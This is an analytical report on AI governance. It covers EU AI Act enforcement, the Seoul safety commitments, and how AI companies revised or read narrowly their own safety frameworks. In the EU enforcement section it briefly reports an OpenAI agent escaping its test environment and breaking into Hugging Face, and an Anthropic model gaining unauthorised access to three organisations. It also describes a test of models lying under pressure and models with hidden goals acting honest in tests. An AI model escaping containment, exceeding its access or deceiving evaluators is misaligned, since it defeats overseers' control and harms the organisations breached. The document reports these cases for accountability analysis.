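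There are some signs of better preparation. The Commission has already published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must make from December 2027. It is taking comments on the draft until January 2027 and has asked organisations to test it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

#### What companies have done since

There is little evidence yet of how companies have reacted to the new dates for high-risk AI systems, which became law only in July 2026. Companies have no duty to report their progress, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has stopped preparing.

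The better evidence concerns a date that mostly held. Gao (高, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by mid-August 2026 more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI described the watermarks and content credentials it uses. The signatures show that companies took the date seriously, but not that they met it, because signing a code takes little effort and systems already on sale had until 2 December to add the marks.

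### Enforcement against general-purpose models

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. It can also restrict or recall a model and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office. The office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

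The powers took effect just after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and transparency and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

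On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall models. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic received questions about the summer's incidents, which also included an Anthropic model gaining unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

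Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent was being tested when it escaped. The Commission would not tell journalists which versions of the models were available in the EU. If a court decided that the Act does not cover models in testing, the Commission could ask about such incidents but might be unable to punish companies for them.

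By late November, the Commission's publicly reported steps were limited to questions and warnings. Three months is a short time for a case against a large company, and a badly prepared fine could fail in court. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which three research and campaign groups, two members of Parliament and several AI researchers urged EU leaders to ensure that the full range of powers is used, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check the computing power and test results that companies report, because the strictest duties still depend on the companies' own declarations.

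Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This makes the EU less dependent on national authorities that do not exist yet. Parliament and the Council said the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff for the work, but they set no date.

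## The Seoul commitments: companies that published late or not at all

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, and four more later made the same promise. Twelve of the twenty had published one by March 2025, and the total was still twelve that December. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft on the due date, missed its own deadline for the final version, and then released a model that broke a limit set in that version. Nonprofits and journalists named late companies, but no government appears to have done so.

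### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, during the AI summit they hosted in Seoul. Each participating company voluntarily agreed to develop its most capable models responsibly, and to show how by publishing a framework on severe risks before the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which also covers what a framework should contain. A company had to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk it would not accept without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It also had to describe the safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. It promised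 to follow its framework and report publicly on how it did so.

The commitments combine a fixed deadline for publication with conditional deadlines for safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. There is no monitor, no procedure for granting extra time and no penalty.

British officials described the promise in firmer terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that leading developers "will" publish frameworks before the French summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the commitments "ensure" that companies will provide transparency and accountability.

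### Who published

Two American nonprofits have tracked the companies' safety policies. METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, lists the companies that have published a policy but does not grade them. The Midas Project, a watchdog, grades each company against the Seoul text. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success, but anyone can check its list against the published policies.

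The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025. An asterisk marks each of the four companies that joined after May 2024.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Already had a framework when they signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published by March 2025 at the latest | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia* |
| Draft on the due date, finished version in August 2025 | xAI |
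| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI*, MiniMax* |

IBM summarised its existing practices but gave no plan for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, called the commitments a "crucial step forward" in a 2024 UK government press release, but the company still had no framework 19 months later.

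Companies that had not published a safety policy within a few weeks of the Paris summit mostly did not publish one later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve policies in March 2025, and the total did not rise for the rest of the year. By contrast, very few governments met the deadline for national climate plans, but most submitted eventually. One likely reason for the difference is that the UN kept asking governments for their plans, whereas no later summit or official reminder gave the companies another date to work towards.

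The latest full count dates from December 2025, so some of the missing companies may have published since. There is little sign of a general improvement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Mistral a failing grade for its overall safety practices. That grade covers much more than whether a company has a framework.

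### Publishing a document and keeping the promise

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not met every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

By coincidence, METR's list also includes ten of the original sixteen companies, but these ten did publish. A company has to publish something to meet every part of the commitment, so about four of the ten must have published a document that fell short. Meta and xAI were two of them.

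METR's later comparison shows some of what was missing. The table covers three elements that the Seoul text calls for, based on the policies as of METR's December 2025 update.

| Companies | Capability thresholds | Conditions for stopping deployment | Conditions for stopping development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
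| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only half of the twelve policies had all three. Cohere's policy focuses on harms such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR counts it as a frontier safety policy but does not count Samsung's framework, so deciding which companies have published one involves some judgement.

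While METR records only whether a policy addresses a subject, the Midas Project also judged how well it did so, and found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Some policies also had generous exceptions. Meta promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was commercially practicable, and Google wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

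A good framework also does not guarantee that a company will keep its other Seoul promises, which included reporting publicly on its models' capabilities and limits. Google had one of the earliest frameworks, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report less than two months after the Paris summit, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

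### xAI: two missed dates and a broken limit

xAI published an eight-page framework on 10 February 2025 with the word "draft" on every page. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that the framework would apply to "future models not currently in development". On the due date, then, it covered neither the models xAI was already selling nor any it was building.

Most of the thresholds were placeholders. For instance, the draft gave the limit for a test of practical virology as "X%", with 15 percent as an example. xAI said it would choose the tests and set the limits in a future version. It also said its plans for preventing loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, were "not yet fully developed". It planned to publish an update within three months, making 10 May 2025 the new deadline.

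xAI gave itself this extra time and chose the date. Unlike the countries that missed the chemical weapons deadline, it did not have to report to anyone in the meantime.

xAI's deadline passed without an update. The Midas Project pointed this out within days, and the trade press reported it, including Çelebi (2025) in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company did not answer Fortune magazine's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

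#### The 50 percent limit

xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Paris summit and more than three months after the deadline xAI had set itself. xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK.

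MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally to find out what the model treats as true, then ask it again in a situation that favours a false answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer.

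The limit was lenient because evasive responses do not count as lies, so a model could pass even if it was honest less than half the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that the earlier model Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of cases and was honest in only 14 percent. The critique also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger it was supposed to address. A model with hidden goals might be perfectly honest in tests to win trust.

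Six days after the date on the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report for a new coding model. The report gives the model's dishonesty rate on MASK as 71.9 percent, well over the limit, which it does not mention.

xAI did explain why the result did not worry it. The company said the high rate might partly result from training the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. It intended the model for writing code and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 at tasks that could help with weapons or hacking.

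This explanation has some merit, since a programmer who wants help with a bug has little reason to care whether the model would make up facts in an unrelated conversation. But the sentence that set the limit made no exception for coding models, and according to the model card, customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger concern with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do.

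If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for a coding model, it could have changed the limit before the release and published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments allow. Instead it set a condition in one document and disregarded it in another less than a week later. This probably did little harm to safety, since the test was a poor measure of danger, but it did more harm to the credibility of xAI's framework, because this was the only numerical limit in it that outsiders could check. The limit on biology and chemistry questions relied on an internal xAI test.

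The finished framework also dropped most of the draft's example limits. xAI reported results for Grok Code Fast 1 on five tests of weapons-related knowledge and hacking, and the model exceeded the draft's example limits on three of them. The comparison is rough because xAI switched off the model's safeguards for these tests, and the draft did not specify whether its limits applied with safeguards on or off.

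#### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI kept the MASK limit for another ten months. Gallagher reports a score of 49 percent for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, and although the article calls this an honesty rate, it apparently means dishonesty. If so, the model passed by a single point. xAI may have worked to bring the rate under the limit, or the result may be chance.

On 30 December 2025 xAI (2025) published a new version, which states that it complies with California's law on frontier AI. The new version left both numerical limits unchanged and repeated, word for word, the August plan to add more thresholds.

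The next version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and dropped both limits. It borrows terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and is more thorough in several ways. It adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks, promises a full assessment at least once a year, and lists events that may lead to extra tests, such as a serious incident. But xAI now decides whether a risk is acceptable through "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

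An overall judgement may well be a better way to assess a model than a single flawed test, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit, which is how they caught the breach in August 2025. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, and companies should explain changes of approach. The June framework gives no reason for removing the limits.

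### How governments responded

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page for the commitments, has two entries in its update log, one for its publication and one for the addition of new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The page does not record which companies complied.

Britain, South Korea and France do not appear to have publicly named any company that missed the deadline, agreed a new date with one or asked one for a plan. They may have pressed companies in private. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, so it had the best opportunity to read out a list of the companies that had published.

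Britain at least had working contact with xAI. The first version of the Grok 4 safety report, published with the August framework, said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. The institute found that without safeguards Grok 4 posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as did other frontier models on the market. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI deleted this passage within two days without announcing the change. The reason is unknown. The episode shows that a government can closely examine a company's models while taking no public position on its overdue framework.

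### Did naming work, or did the law?

The fixed date probably had the largest effect. Three signatories had a framework in May 2024, and within ten months twelve did, with several of the frameworks appearing in the last days before the summit. But writing a document requires very little of a company, and the record is what Downs and colleagues would expect from an undemanding promise.

The best evidence that naming late companies can get them to publish is xAI in the summer of 2025. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged the company to strengthen its draft framework and publish test results with its models, and Fortune criticised it for not publishing a report on Grok 4. About five weeks after the Fortune article, xAI published a finished framework and its first safety reports, as its critics had asked. An earlier round of naming, by contrast,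 had produced nothing visible in three months.

However, the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August, 18 days before xAI published the framework, and xAI had always said an update was coming. Press attention may have affected which month xAI published in, but it is hard to conclude more than that. California's law cannot explain the August version, because the state legislature had not yet passed the law.

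The other late companies are stronger evidence that publicly naming companies is ineffective. METR and the Midas Project had published their records by early 2025, and the Midas Project singled out Mistral in its announcement. Yet no new company joined METR's list between March and December. Unlike FATF's grey list, these records do not seem to have led customers or investors to pull back. xAI also attracted far more coverage than Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute, so being named by a watchdog may have little effect on a company with a less famous owner.

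The later versions of xAI's safety framework are more clearly connected to the law. One cites California's law and appeared two days before that law took effect. The other cites the EU code and took effect about a month before the European Commission gained the power to impose fines. xAI had missed both of its voluntary deadlines in 2025, but it had a new version ready before each of these legal dates.

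The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. All five had published before, so this shows that the law prompted updates, not that it made companies publish if they had ignored the Seoul date. The French company Mistral still had nothing on METR's list four months after the EU's duties began. However, the EU could not yet fine anyone, and a company can give documents to the regulator without publishing them.

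Making frameworks legally binding may also discourage companies from making precise promises. METR quotes a provision of California's law that requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that breaks a numerical limit it has published now risks a penalty as well as criticism. The index found that the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and xAI's latest version lacks them. But xAI kept its MASK limit for the first six months that California's law applied, so fear of the law explains at most part of its decision to drop the limit.

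## Safety frameworks revised as their conditions came due

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Stronger safeguards first came due in May 2025. Anthropic introduced them on time, eight days after narrowing the security standard they had to meet. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Critics have accused OpenAI and Google of interpreting their own rules in ways that let them release models with fewer safeguards or fewer published tests.

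### Who decides that a deadline has arrived

Under a safety framework, safeguards are due when the company's tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies differ on the stage at which the safeguards must be in place. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires them before release for models at its "High" capability level, and during development as well for models at its "Critical" level.

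The company that makes a safety commitment also runs the tests and interprets the results. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decided whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They also resolved any unintentional ambiguity in the policy's wording. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body.

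It made sense to begin this way because the companies had the models and most of the expertise, and nobody in 2023 knew exactly which tests or safeguards later models would need. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates. But a company that finds a duty inconvenient can conclude that its model is below the threshold, read the duty narrowly or rewrite it. Under the ozone treaty, a country that misses a deadline also supplies its own data, but a committee of other countries examines it, and only the parties together can change the rules.

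### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published its first policy two months after releasing Claude 2. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and put Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two.

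Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. It also had to define ASL-4 and design tests for it. Before Anthropic released the model, experts had to try to misuse it and fail. If Anthropic could not keep up with these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

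The tests were supposed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) and would set them to trigger at a sixth of the danger level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that just passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, which would trigger the warning while the model was still about a third below the danger level.

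If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It could resume if it decided that the test was too cautious, but only after designing new tests and updating the policy. Anthropic could substantially loosen these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

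In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was "unilaterally adopting" the protocols. The original announcement also went further than the policy's list of duties by committing Anthropic to write the ASL-4 safeguards, not just the tests, before it reached ASL-3.

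### October 2024: a deadline missed by three days

The first major revision took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how the company would determine when those safeguards were due.

Anthropic also disclosed where it had fallen short in the policy's first year. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months so staff would not have to rush. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and the new policy dropped that figure because Anthropic could not predict capabilities precisely enough to use it.

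The three-day delay did no harm, and outsiders would probably never have known about it. The explanation is also plausible, since a thorough test every six months may well be better than a hurried one every three. Dropping the margin matters more because outsiders lost a fixed standard for judging whether Anthropic was testing early enough, though Anthropic was right not to rely on a number it could not measure.

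The revision also stopped treating early signs of autonomy as a trigger for ASL-3, because Anthropic no longer thought this ability alone justified the stronger safeguards. These signs would now lead to more tests and faster preparation. The revision added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and new written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

### Spring 2025: the condition comes due

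On 31 March 2025, five weeks after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each level before developing models at the level below. It said dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but left the matching safeguards for a future update.

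The next change took effect on 14 May. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic applied that label to anyone with standing access to the systems that process model weights and anyone who could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal a model.

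Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, and under its policy that was enough. The duties it had set itself in 2023 then stood as follows:

| Due with the first ASL-3 model | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security against theft by non-state attackers | In place, under the standard narrowed eight days earlier |
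| Protection against misuse before release | In place, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers |
| Definition of ASL-4 and tests for it | Some higher thresholds defined, after Anthropic had dropped the general promise |
| Written ASL-4 safeguards | Largely missing |

The misuse safeguards are the best evidence that a conditional deadline can work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies and later joined Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like this policy. He is not neutral, but the policy gave many teams the same target, and Anthropic met it without waiting for proof of danger.

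The security change is harder to judge. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats the original explanation that a terrorist would be more likely to get help by tricking a public model than by stealing one, and that few employees could steal one anyway. That argument about risk is reasonable, but Karnofsky later wrote that some staff had understood the standard to cover employees with authorised access to the weights, and that meeting it would have been unrealistic in the time available. Being unable to meet the standard in time would be a separate reason to change it, and Anthropic published only the argument that it was unnecessary.

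### February 2026: the promise to pause goes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still promises to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models, which at first meant those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The difference from 2023 depends on the state of the race:

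| Situation when Anthropic cannot show that its model is safe enough | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| The race is close and every rival has strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| The race is close and at least one rival does not | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No duty to delay |

In a close race, one careless rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay. If every company adopted these terms, any two without adequate safeguards would release each other from that duty.

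The change also gave Anthropic new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism, but the company's executives still decide what to do.

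Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and added that it might pause in situations the policy does not cover. In May it redefined the threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team. Now it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

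Under the July revision's definition, AI could be doing much of the work of improving AI before the duties for highly capable models apply. The threshold would be crossed if AI doubled the overall rate of progress. Anthropic measures progress in multiples, so doubling the rate means squaring a year's improvement. If progress is normally ninefold a year, double the rate is 81-fold. Now suppose that progress without AI's help would slow to threefold a year, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate compared with working without them, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress has not sped up. It would count the threshold as crossed if the models could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost. The definition fits Anthropic's aim of marking the start of runaway acceleration.

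### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its thresholds had not provided the clear warnings it had expected would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

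Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made it harder to be honest about a model's capabilities, because admitting that it had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. As Gallagher reports, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" but does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

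This is a problem for any regime in which the party that would bear the consequences of a finding also makes it. Removing the consequences makes honest reporting easier, but having someone else make the finding would also make it easier while keeping the consequences in place. The new policy moves only slightly in that direction, because it requires outside review in few cases and the review does not bind the company.

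Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. Futurism quotes him as telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". A careful company that stops while careless ones continue loses its influence and lets them set the pace. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone.

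The argument has force, but it is about whether a pause would be useful, not whether Anthropic could pause. Anthropic can always stop training a model, whereas companies could not follow European AI standards that did not exist. It may be impossible to build security that can withstand state attackers while keeping pace with competitors, but the 2023 policy was written for that situation and required Anthropic to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

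### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats the revision as a question of trust because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that people were wrong to see it as an unbreakable promise, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Outsiders had good reason to read it as a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place.

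By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent protection. To use this exception, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to act. Version 3.0 says the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen", which means the company removed the general rule before it needed the exception. Karnofsky argues that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a worse message, and that few people would have been alarmed if Anthropic had used the footnote.

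Some critics had expected this outcome. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that a rule for only one company was bound to fail, but concludes instead that an independent body should write the standards, as one does for US company accounts, and that the law should apply them to everyone.

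Other critics had believed the company. One reported hearing from Anthropic employees, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because they expected Anthropic to pause if the danger passed a threshold. Critics also objected that a company has not really committed to a pause if it can change the terms at any time. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Private conversations are hard to check, but these accounts are consistent with Anthropic's public description of the pause as a commitment.

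#### What the revision cost

The harm to Anthropic seems to have been mostly reputational. No regulator could fine it for changing a voluntary policy, and it complies with California's law through a separate, thinner document. Gallagher put the company's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, but wrote within weeks of the revision, too early for the figure to show any effect on sales. Gallagher does not report that any customers or investors left. The harm may grow if Anthropic asks rivals or governments to rely on another conditional promise.

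### OpenAI: which safeguards were due?

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

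OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's footnote, and both leave the decision to the company, but OpenAI's has two stricter terms. OpenAI can act only after a rival has released the system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI also set a vague limit on how far it could lower its protection.

A dispute over a different part of the framework followed in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

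OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot act for long without supervision has fewer chances to cause harm on its own. But this reading makes the duty depend on a condition that OpenAI cannot reliably test, so the safeguards might never be required. A company that discovers such a gap could apply the safeguards until it has a test, as Anthropic did with biological risks in 2025, or it could correct the text before the release, so that outsiders can see that the commitment has changed and judge the revision.

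### Google: what counts as a new model?

Google's disputes have been about when it must publish its safety reports. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published the safety report, or model card, only about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety and that the card would follow with general availability. Experimental releases can be a sensible way to find problems, but the public was already using this one. If the duty to publish begins only at general availability, the company can postpone it by keeping the experimental label.

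On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but Google published none with the update.

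A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that the results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

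That inference is plausible but not proven. Deep Think also uses more computing power per answer than the ordinary model, which may explain part of the gap in scores. But even on Google's account, a jump this large looks like a material increase in performance, whatever the underlying model. If Google did carry out the evaluations, the failure was one of disclosure and lasted about a week.

### Telling a correction from an escape

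Any rule about a new technology will need correcting, so a company's decision to revise its framework proves little by itself. Outsiders cannot see the company's motives, but they can check how close the duty was to coming due when the company changed it, how much notice the company gave, whether its reasons address the actual problem, whether anyone independent reviewed the change, and what duty replaced the old one.

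Anthropic gives poor notice of changes to its safety policy. Every entry in its public version log, from October 2024 to May 2026, has the same date as the change it describes. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to update the public text before a change took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to do so on the same day. Karnofsky had pushed for the February revision for about a year, so Anthropic had time to publish a draft. No independent body had to approve any of the changes, because the board needs only to consult the Trust.

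The other tests separate the cases better:

| Change or reading | How close the duty was | Main reason given | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer test interval | Already missed by three days | Rushed tests were worse | A six-month deadline |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no need to define the next level in advance | Seven weeks away | Capabilities do not come in neat levels | A review of thresholds at each upgrade |
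| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders excluded | Eight days away | Theft by staff adds little risk | Nothing |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no unilateral pause | Perhaps within two years | Rivals would continue | Risk Reports, a roadmap and narrower duties to delay |
| Anthropic, July 2026: research threshold redefined | Unclear | The old wording was hard to apply | A more detailed threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on rivals | No immediate use | Rivals may lower their safeguards | Conditions on any adjustment |
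| OpenAI, February 2026: narrow reading | Due at release | The wording was ambiguous | Other safeguards |
| Google, February 2026: no new published evaluations | Due at release | Earlier evaluations applied | Further evaluations, unpublished |

The longer test interval looks like an honest correction, because Anthropic disclosed the miss and kept a deadline. The exclusion of insiders looks most like an escape from a commitment. It came days before the standard applied, nothing replaced the dropped requirement, and Karnofsky's later account suggests that lack of time was part of the problem. The practical harm may still have been small if Anthropic was right about how an attacker would get help.

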